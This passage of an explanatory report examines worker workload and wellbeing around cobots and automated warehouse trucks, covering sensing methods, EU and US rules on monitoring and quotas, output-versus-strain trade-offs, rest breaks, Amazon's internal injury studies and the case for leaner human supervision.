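The signal comes from a camera that measures depth as well as colour. Software tracks the person's head, upper body and hands, and divides the workspace into areas for parts, assembly, instructions and the robot. From these movements, it infers what kind of demand the person faces. Someone who keeps looking back at the instructions may be unsure what to do, while someone whose hands stop during a handover may be hesitating. The software calculates hesitation as:

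hesitation = time with nearly still hands ÷ time spent working with the robot

The software treats still hands as hesitation only while a shared step is unfinished, so a person resting between steps does not appear hesitant. A pause counts only if a hand stays below a set speed for a set time. The software also ignores brief glances, and registers a shift of attention only if more than half of the recent images show it on the new area. The system could respond by slowing the handover if the person hesitates, or by simplifying the instructions if they keep switching between areas.

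Ten people tried the system at three levels of difficulty. Their workload ratings rose with difficulty. The camera's overall score was significantly related to heart measurements in seven of the nine people with complete data. Xiong and colleagues call the score a behavioural proxy for workload, not a direct measure of it.

Factory studies are rarer. Pereira and colleagues describe the wearable-sensor trial led by Mohapatra, and a study in which Menanno and colleagues used video to find strenuous tasks and give them to a cobot.

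| Study | People | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory assembly with a robot | Camera score related to heart measurements in 7 of 9 people |
| Mohapatra and colleagues | 43 | Working factory | Sensors predicted physical fatigue, but models transferred poorly between demographic groups |
| Menanno and colleagues | 1 | Recorded video, analysed afterwards | Ergonomic stress fell by 13% after a redesign |

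Neither system studied in a factory adjusted the work as it went along. Mohapatra's system showed a fatigue score on a dashboard but could not turn it into an instruction for the worker or the scheduler. Some laboratory robots do adapt. Xiong and colleagues describe a system by Manzardo and colleagues that changes the robot's speed and path according to where a person looks and how wide their pupils are. Pereira and colleagues point out that such robots alter only their own movements, not the schedule. A technician whose cobot slows down may therefore fall behind an unchanged target.

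Even an accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose a system checks the truck supervisor every 5 minutes, detects 90% of overloaded periods and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the supervisor is overloaded 5% of the time, an eight-hour shift has about 5 overloaded periods and 91 others. The system raises about 13 alarms, 9 of them false. These false alarms do little harm if the system responds with a minor change, such as holding back less important messages, but calling a colleague to the desk 13 times a shift would soon annoy the people involved.

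### Catching overload or adding to it

The case for sensing is that busy people judge their own state poorly and that workload ratings usually come too late. A sensor might detect that a supervisor is struggling before they release a damaged pallet. Kalischko and Riedl list better planning and greater worker safety among the possible benefits of workplace monitoring technology. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a factory that uses workers' position, movement or breathing to detect an accident and send help.

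Critics reply that being watched is itself stressful, and the workplace studies support this. Being watched may also distort the measurement. If a camera makes a supervisor nervous, their pulse goes up, and the software may classify them as having too many trucks. If technicians learn that still hands count as hesitation, they may keep their hands moving.

The other objection is that managers can use the data for something else. Pereira and colleagues describe a platform that combines physiological and production data for managers to analyse afterwards, but does not adjust anyone's work. A manager could use such a system to learn which workers tire first, and those workers would get no relief from it.

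For routine use, the critics have the better case at present. Monitoring is associated with slightly higher stress in real workplaces, and the benefit of live sensing in factories is still unproven. The case for sensing is stronger where fatigue could quickly kill someone, such as when driving a heavy forklift. The warehouse should first use the request log, which already shows the queue length. It should add a sensor at the supervisor's desk only if a trial shows that the sensor detects overload that the log doesn't show, without raising supervisors' frustration ratings.

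A system that adapts to the worker should only be able to reduce the pace of work, and the worker should decide when to raise it again. Otherwise, software that slows a cobot when the technician looks strained could also speed it up whenever the technician looks comfortable, leaving technicians little time at a comfortable pace.

### Emotions, stress and fatigue under the AI Act

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which includes a person's face, voice, heartbeat and way of typing. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

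The act's preamble lists anger, sadness and satisfaction among the emotions it means, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A camera that warns a forklift driver whose eyelids are drooping is therefore outside the ban. The European Commission is stricter about stress. Its *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) say the exception does not allow general monitoring of stress levels at work, even for health or safety, and that a system to detect burnout or depression would remain banned. "Safety" here means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. The Commission also expects employers to use permitted systems only where strictly necessary.

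Mental workload falls between fatigue and stress, and neither list mentions it. With the same camera and calculations, a supplier could describe a system like the one Xiong and colleagues built as a measure of where people direct their attention, which sounds more lawful than a stress detector. A laboratory system by Bussolan and colleagues, which recognises stress from body signals, facial movements and the voice, would be hard to defend in an ordinary European factory. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts may rule differently.

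An employer can avoid most of this uncertainty by estimating workload from the queue of requests, which involves no biometric data. If the employer instead uses emotion recognition under the medical or safety exception, the system counts as high-risk, and the duties for such systems start in December 2027.

### Quota laws and European proposals

Some American states regulate the pace of warehouse work. Under a California law in force since 2022, large warehouse employers must tell workers in writing about any quota that applies to them and the penalty for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including reasonable time to walk there) or following safety law. A worker who believes a quota has broken this rule can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

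The California law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across their warehouses in the state. A 2-minute limit per request would probably count as a quota under the law if the employer could discipline a truck supervisor for exceeding it. The law sets no maximum pace, so an employer can still set a punishing one between breaks, as long as workers know about it and can meet it safely.

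Employers may also deny that they have quotas. In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fines and argued that it evaluated workers against their peers instead of using fixed quotas. Such comparisons can be harsher than a quota. If the slowest tenth of packers get a warning every month, speeding up the whole team doesn't reduce the number of warnings.

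The European Union has no general law on algorithmic management. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, bans platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state and requires human oversight of automated decisions. But the directive covers only people who work through platforms such as delivery apps, so it does not protect the warehouse's packers.

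In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules for all workers. These would require employers to inform and consult staff about these systems, leave decisions such as dismissals to people, and ban the processing of data about workers' emotional, psychological or neurological state. The Parliament cannot introduce such a law itself, but that month the Commission began consulting unions and employers' organisations on a Quality Jobs Act. The consultation covers algorithmic management, and a proposal is planned for the end of 2026. The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, and a directive would also need national laws to take effect. Until then, the warehouse will have to write its own rules, ideally in an agreement with its workers.

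### Rules for the data

Pfister argues that designers should address privacy and other human values when they write the requirements. By the time a system is running, the warehouse may already hold data it never needed. For each measurement, the employer should write down one purpose and the decision it will support. For example, the software uses the number of waiting requests to determine when to offer work to a colleague. The system should not record a supervisor's pulse if nobody can name a decision it would change. Using a measurement for a new purpose should require a new agreement with the workers' representatives. The tester can pick ten pieces of stored data at random and ask what each is for.

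Workers should be able to see everything the system holds about them, in a form they can understand, and correct mistakes. Managers should see only figures for the whole team, and none for groups small enough to reveal who is who. Nobody should be able to use data about a worker's body or estimated state for discipline, pay or shift assignments. To check the limit on managers' access, the tester logs in with a manager's account and tries to open one supervisor's record. The system passes if it blocks access, records the attempt and notifies the supervisor.

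Deletion should begin with the most sensitive data. A camera that measures head direction can discard each image as soon as it has calculated the angle, and the site can delete estimates of a person's state at the end of the shift. The manufacturer must keep some safety records for years, so it should store logs of what the trucks did separately from any data about the supervisor's body. The tester then searches for data that should have been deleted, including in backups and the supplier's copies.

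A right to refuse monitoring means little if refusing leaves workers worse off. European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. A supervisor who declines a sensor should therefore get the same limits on trucks and waiting requests as one who accepts it, calculated from the request log, and should not have to give a reason. Once a year, the workers' representatives can compare the shifts, pay and warnings of people who refused with those of people who accepted. If everyone has accepted, the representatives should ask a few people in private whether they felt free to refuse.

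## What the requirements cost in output and what they return

Letting a supervisor refuse a sensor costs the warehouse almost nothing, but a limit of 8 trucks per supervisor means paying three people to look after 24 trucks. The employer will ask what it gains by paying the third. A few requirements should apply regardless of their cost or return.

### Limits and goals

A hard limit is a requirement that the employer may not break to increase output. For example, no truck may enter an aisle while someone is on foot in it, even if the last lorry of the day is about to leave half empty. A goal is something the employer weighs against output, such as a shorter wait for stalled trucks.

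The difference shows once somebody puts the requirements into planning software. If strain is a goal, the planner gives it a weight and the software looks for the plan with the highest score:

score = output − weight × strain

If the software gives strain a fixed weight against output, a large enough order can justify any amount of strain. A limit on strain prevents this, because the software then compares only plans that stay within it.

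Limits have a weakness too, since an employer who is just inside one has no further reason to improve. The warehouse could therefore require supervisors to be less than 70% busy and treat any further reduction as a goal. It should also set few limits, because if a site makes every figure a limit, there may be no plan that meets them all, and managers will decide among themselves which to ignore.

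The 70% figure is uncertain, but it is still a limit because managers would otherwise argue for an exception on every busy day. The site can revise the figure after a trial, but not in the middle of a shift.

### What the third supervisor adds

The queue model used to set the limit also gives the resulting loss of output. The last column shows how often a truck stands still for longer than the 5 minutes production can tolerate.

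| Arrangement | Each supervisor busy | Trucks running | Stops over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supervisors, 12 trucks each | 88% | 17.6 | 58% |
| Two supervisors sharing all 24 | 92% | 18.5 | 52% |
| Three supervisors, 8 trucks each | 66% | 19.9 | 32% |
| Three supervisors sharing all 24 | 70% | 21.1 | 15% |
| Four supervisors, 6 trucks each | 52% | 20.6 | 22% |

With separate groups of trucks, the third supervisor keeps 2.2 more trucks running (before rounding), and the employer has to weigh that gain against the supervisor's wage. Suppose a supervisor costs €36 an hour. The third one covers that cost if a running truck is worth more than about €16 an hour. If it is worth only €10, the third supervisor costs a net of about €14 an hour, or about €54,000 a year for a site that runs 4,000 hours.

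The €10 does not include the extra production lost to stuck trucks when there are two supervisors instead of three. In an eight-hour shift, trucks would be stuck for more than 5 minutes about 250 times with two supervisors and about 150 times with three, though the model probably overstates both figures.

The calculation also leaves out errors. Two supervisors would handle about 210,000 requests a year. If one request in 100 involved a damaged pallet, and the share that supervisors missed was 5 percentage points higher when they were busy 88% of the time, about 100 more damaged loads would get through each year. At €200 per load, avoiding that loss would reduce the net yearly cost of a third supervisor from €54,000 to about €33,000. If the heavier workload also caused one more supervisor to leave each year, the cost of hiring and training a replacement could offset much of the remaining €33,000.

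Injuries should stay out of the sum altogether, because they come under a limit.

### The Pareto front and who chooses a point on it

In the table, three supervisors who share all the trucks keep more of them running than three who each supervise their own 8 trucks, but are slightly busier. Engineers say that such designs lie on the Pareto front, meaning that no other available design improves one aim without making another worse.

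A site that is not on the trade-off front can improve output and wellbeing at once. Suppose the warehouse prevented one stop in five by clearing its aisles and getting its suppliers to print better labels. Trucks would then run for 25 minutes between requests instead of 20. Three supervisors with 8 trucks each would be busy 56% of the time instead of 66%, and 21.0 of the 24 trucks would be running instead of 19.9. An employer who says that output and wellbeing conflict should first show that no improvement of this kind is left.

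The shadow price of a limit is the extra output the site could get by loosening the limit by one unit:

shadow price = best output with the looser limit − best output with the present one

If the site had spare trucks, raising the limit from 8 to 9 per supervisor would add 0.65 running trucks for each supervisor. Raising it from 11 to 12 would add only 0.43, because the supervisor is already the bottleneck. With 24 trucks and three supervisors, going from 8 to 9 adds nothing because every truck is already assigned. The limit's shadow price is then zero, and it costs the employer something only if it prevents cutting a post.

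An engineer can use a high shadow price to find where an improvement would be worth most, but a high price does not mean the limit is wrong. The price also rises when a late order makes each truck more valuable, so managers have the strongest reason to break a limit on the days when supervisors are busiest.

Software can calculate the trade-off front between running trucks and supervisors' strain, but choosing a point on it means deciding how much strain one more running truck is worth. By default the employer decides, even though it benefits from the extra truck while the supervisors bear the strain. That is a good reason for the employer to agree the choice with the supervisors, and for the law to rule out part of the front.

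The front may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed planning models for people who work with robots, including one by Chand and Lu that balances the time per product against each worker's physical fatigue. Many such models use assumed rates of fatigue and recovery instead of measured ones. Chand and Lu's model allows for differences in muscle strength, but holds each person's rates of fatigue and recovery constant throughout repeated work. A planner who underestimates fatigue will draw a front on which hard work looks less tiring than it is.

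### Operators who may fix the machine

Giving people more control over their work can improve a site's performance. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, studied a factory with computer-controlled assembly machines. At first, operators only ran and watched the machines, and called in engineers or other specialists when something went wrong. The company then redesigned the job so that operators dealt with most problems themselves.

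Downtime fell, especially on "high-variance" systems, where problems are frequent and hard to predict. Operators also reported more satisfaction with the work itself and less pressure, although they now had more responsibility. This fits Karasek's demand-control model.

The second study explains where the gain came from. A new payment system on a robotics line had led operators to take on more of the fault handling. *Operator work design and robotics system performance* (Wall, Jackson and Davids, 1992) compared 101 shifts before the change with 127 after it. The line ran for a growing share of the time, at first because operators responded faster, so each fault caused less downtime. Later, operators also prevented faults, which increased running time further.

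The new pay may explain part of the improvement, since it may have made people try harder. But effort alone would probably have improved results at once, whereas prevention came later, which fits with operators learning what caused the faults. Both studies are more than 30 years old and concern machines far simpler than a fleet that plans its own routes. An operator can often see why an assembly machine has jammed, but not why a learned model misjudged a load.

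The studies suggest giving warehouse supervisors some authority to address the causes of the problems they handle. A supervisor who has released 30 trucks with the same supplier's unreadable labels could be allowed to hold that supplier's next delivery for relabelling. This takes time away from the queue of requests, so a site that fills every minute of a supervisor's shift with requests will not get the later gain that Wall and colleagues found.

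### Breaks that pay for themselves

The psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin wrote in 1902 of "worthwhile breaks", which restore at least as much output as workers lose by stopping. *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance* (Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge, 2016) tested this idea by pooling 11 samples, with 705 people in total. Each study compared people who had extra scheduled breaks of 3 to 10 minutes with people who did not. The tasks included surgery, farm work, call-centre work and data entry.

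The extra breaks took up 9.3% of working time on average. Even so, the quantity of work was slightly higher with them (by 0.12 standard deviations), the quality rose a little more (by 0.23), and strain did not increase. The average person with extra breaks produced more work than about 55% of people without them and made fewer errors than about 59%.

Wendsche and colleagues offer several explanations besides recovery. People take fewer unofficial breaks when they have official ones, and they tend to speed up when a break is near. But breaks can also interrupt a task, which people then need a moment to get back into, and those who must finish the same work in less time may rush and make mistakes. A company that tries extra breaks should therefore keep the same daily target only if it has checked that people can meet it without rushing. It should also count output over the whole shift, because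 people who lose 9.3% of their working time must work about 10% faster to produce the same amount.

A later review is less encouraging about output. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples totalling 2,335 people who took breaks of up to 10 minutes. The breaks made people feel more vigorous and less tired, both by about a third of a standard deviation. The overall effect on performance was half that size and could have been due to chance. It was clear only for tasks that demanded little thought, and it grew with the length of the break. Albulescu and colleagues suspect that people need more than 10 minutes to recover from very draining work.

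A packer may therefore produce as much with extra breaks as without them. An employer should not count on this for a truck supervisor, for whom the main reason for a short break is to reduce fatigue.

People may also be poor judges of when to stop. The economists Schubert and Wang argue that workers who do not know how rest affects their output may work too much, and could take more breaks without producing less. This is a reason to schedule some breaks instead of leaving them all to the supervisor's choice.

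Supervisors' breaks reduce output unless a relief supervisor covers them. If each of the three supervisors takes 10 minutes every 2 hours, one of them is away a quarter of the time. If the other two keep to 8 trucks each, the absent supervisor's trucks have to park, and the average number running over the shift falls from 19.9 to 18.2. A relief supervisor for 2 hours of an eight-hour shift avoids this. Relief costs €36 an hour and keeps 6.6 trucks running that would otherwise be parked, so it is worth the money even if a running truck brings in only €10 an hour.

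### Speed and injury at Amazon

Relabelling and relief cover reduce output only slightly. The hard cases are those where the pace of work itself harms operators. The most detailed account of such a conflict is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which deals with health and labour. It describes internal studies at Amazon, based partly on company documents and partly on testimony in a court case. The committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, is a long-standing critic of the company.

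Amazon started Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why its injury rate had fallen by 40% early in the pandemic. The team analysed the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Amazon had temporarily paused its automatic warnings to the slowest workers and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, and both policies seemed to have helped. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. For an average full-time worker, each 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury.

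The team proposed extending the pause while it kept studying the effect, and apparently also proposed testing new time-off policies at some sites. Managers declined and asked for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". By October 2020, the team had suggested limiting the warnings to the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon brought them back that month at 3%, but later returned to 5%.

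The team also changed its goal to finding the fastest pace that would keep the likelihood of injury below a threshold. It calculated that pickers in robotic warehouses could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without an increase in injuries. This would have required several other changes, including full staffing and over 600% more unpaid time off. It would also have required many more written warnings, which the team had linked to injury.

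If a safety limit is set at today's injury rate, with no goal of reducing injuries further, a company can use every safety improvement to speed up work, leaving workers no safer than before.

The best evidence of the effect on output comes from a trial of job rotation. In 2021, pickers at one Amazon warehouse in Washington State spent at least a quarter of each shift on other work. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and nerves) fell by half. The average rate dropped 13%, from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. A manager who judged the trial after the first weeks would have seen only the drop. The trial lasted about three months at a single site, so the fall in injuries may be partly due to chance. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, although the company has said publicly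 that it uses some form of job rotation.

Another study, Project Elderwand, looked for the number of picks at which the risk to the lower back becomes too high. It put the limit at 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, while pickers averaged 2,398. The team proposed software that would make pickers pause if they were on course to exceed the limit. A site that enforced the limit would have needed about 24% more picker shifts to keep output the same.

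The benefit is harder to work out. The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the estimate may assume that risk is proportional to picks. The same document says that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for each extra 100 items, which would make the reduction only 3% to 4%. The two figures may refer to different kinds of injury, but they are too far apart for an employer to judge how much the limit would reduce injuries.

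Amazon approved a small trial of the software but did not adopt the limit. Its lawyers said the tool did not work effectively, and a company witness explained that the software could not enforce the limit. That is a reason to find another way to enforce the limit, but it is not evidence about whether the limit is right.

Amazon rejects the committee's account, calls Soteria flawed and says it never used the paper. It says its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, while deliveries got faster because it moved products closer to customers and cut out steps. It adds that a Washington State judge, after six weeks of testimony, threw out citations against the company and found that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous.

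The company's explanation of faster delivery is plausible, and it describes a move towards the front. But delivery speed is not picking speed, so the fall in injuries does not show that a picker can safely work faster. A second internal team, Core AI, studied picking speed and found fewer injuries among faster workers. However, it compared speed and injury on the same day, and acknowledged that some people may have slowed down because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the rates workers were told to reach.

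Soteria also has problems. The pandemic changed many things at once, and people with plenty of time off may stay at home with a sore back instead of reporting it. The committee could not examine the data behind either analysis. The documents are therefore better evidence of the reason managers gave for declining the proposals than of how many injuries the proposals would have prevented.

Some lawmakers want to limit companies' freedom to trade workers' safety for output. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act would prohibit speed quotas that lead to high rates of injury (Senator Markey's office, 2024). No warehouse covered by the ban could then use such quotas to undercut the others.

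### Should supervision shrink?

Some people in industry think too much human supervision already slows companies down. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* describes an AI system that reviews production plans overnight and produces a long list of recommendations by morning. Somebody must approve each one before it can take effect. This keeps the manufacturer formally in control but creates a bottleneck. It may not make the system safer either, because automation bias can lead people to approve recommendations without properly checking them.

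On this view, a company should sort decisions by how much harm an error would do, how easily the decision could be reversed and how uncertain the system is. Software gets authority over one class of decision at a time, after its recommendations have matched those of experienced staff, and loses that authority if conditions change. People then focus on the cases that need their attention. The argument is stronger given the finding that a person checking an AI often does worse than the better of the two would alone. Several people quoted in support of this view work for companies that sell such software, but the bottleneck is real regardless.

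The warehouse's software update, which lets each truck run for 40 minutes between requests, could be an argument for fewer supervisors. If the remaining requests still take 2 minutes each, two supervisors with 12 trucks each keep 21.9 running and are busy only 55% of the time, well within the ceiling. Keeping a third would add less than half a running truck, so the employer would be paying almost all of that supervisor's wage for something other than output.

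The opposing argument is that a third supervisor may still be worth the wage. The update may leave people with only the difficult requests, as Bainbridge warned, and these may take 5 minutes each instead of 2. Two supervisors would then keep only 15.2 trucks running, and a third would add 3.2. The update could therefore make the third supervisor nearly useless or more valuable than before, depending on how long the remaining requests take, which nobody will know until the new version is running.

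A site can measure handling time within weeks, but the cost of a rare failure is much harder to see. Suppose that cutting the third supervisor post makes a truck more likely to bring down a storage rack, an accident that would hurt nobody but close the warehouse at a cost of €1 million. The cut saves €54,000 a year under the original assumptions, so it loses money on average if it raises the yearly risk of such an accident by more than 5.4 percentage points. If it raises that risk by 10 points, there is still a 59% chance that five years pass without an extra accident, and by then the manager who made the cut will most likely have moved on with a good record.

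Defenders of leaner supervision can fairly reply that a third person watching a quiet screen might miss the failing truck too, since people watch badly when nothing happens. Extra staff protect the site only if they have work that keeps them in practice, such as handling a share of the trucks by hand or tracing the causes of stops. Without such work, a company may pay for three supervisors and not get the protection it expected.

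### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Industrial figures from 2026 mostly measure speed. The Silverline inspection trial reported the time saved but not the number of missed defects. Business Standard reports that Schneider Electric halved the training period for new technicians by giving them glasses that display equipment data and suggested solutions, which the technicians check and improve. According to the same column, factories need fewer people for judgement than they once needed to run machines. None of this shows how well the smaller or newer crews cope when the software is wrong.

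Accident records could show whether lean crews raise the risk of serious accidents, but only if companies pool them. A researcher would need about 430 years of operation with lean crews and another 430 with full crews to distinguish a 5% yearly chance of a serious accident from a 10% chance with the usual statistical reliability. One warehouse could never collect that much data, but a truck manufacturer with 200 customers could do so in under five years if half of them used lean crews and all of them reported accidents and crew sizes in the same way. Customers who choose lean crews may differ from the rest in other ways, so it would be better to choose at random which sites cut a post first.

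The warehouse could get an answer faster by planting faults, such as a leaning load or a truck whose position freezes on the map. About 200 planted faults with each crew size are enough to distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one. After the software update, the warehouse could alternate weekly between two and three supervisors at the desk for six months, planting 15 or 16 faults a week. In the two-person weeks, the third supervisor would work on the causes of stops. The warehouse would record the number of trucks running over whole shifts, minutes per request, planted faults caught, and ratings of effort and frustration.

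If two supervisors catch as many faults as three and stay below 70%, the employer has a good case for reassigning the third to preventing stops. Abolishing the post would be premature, because six months is too short for skills to fade. The trial should run again a year later with the people who have worked in the smaller crew.
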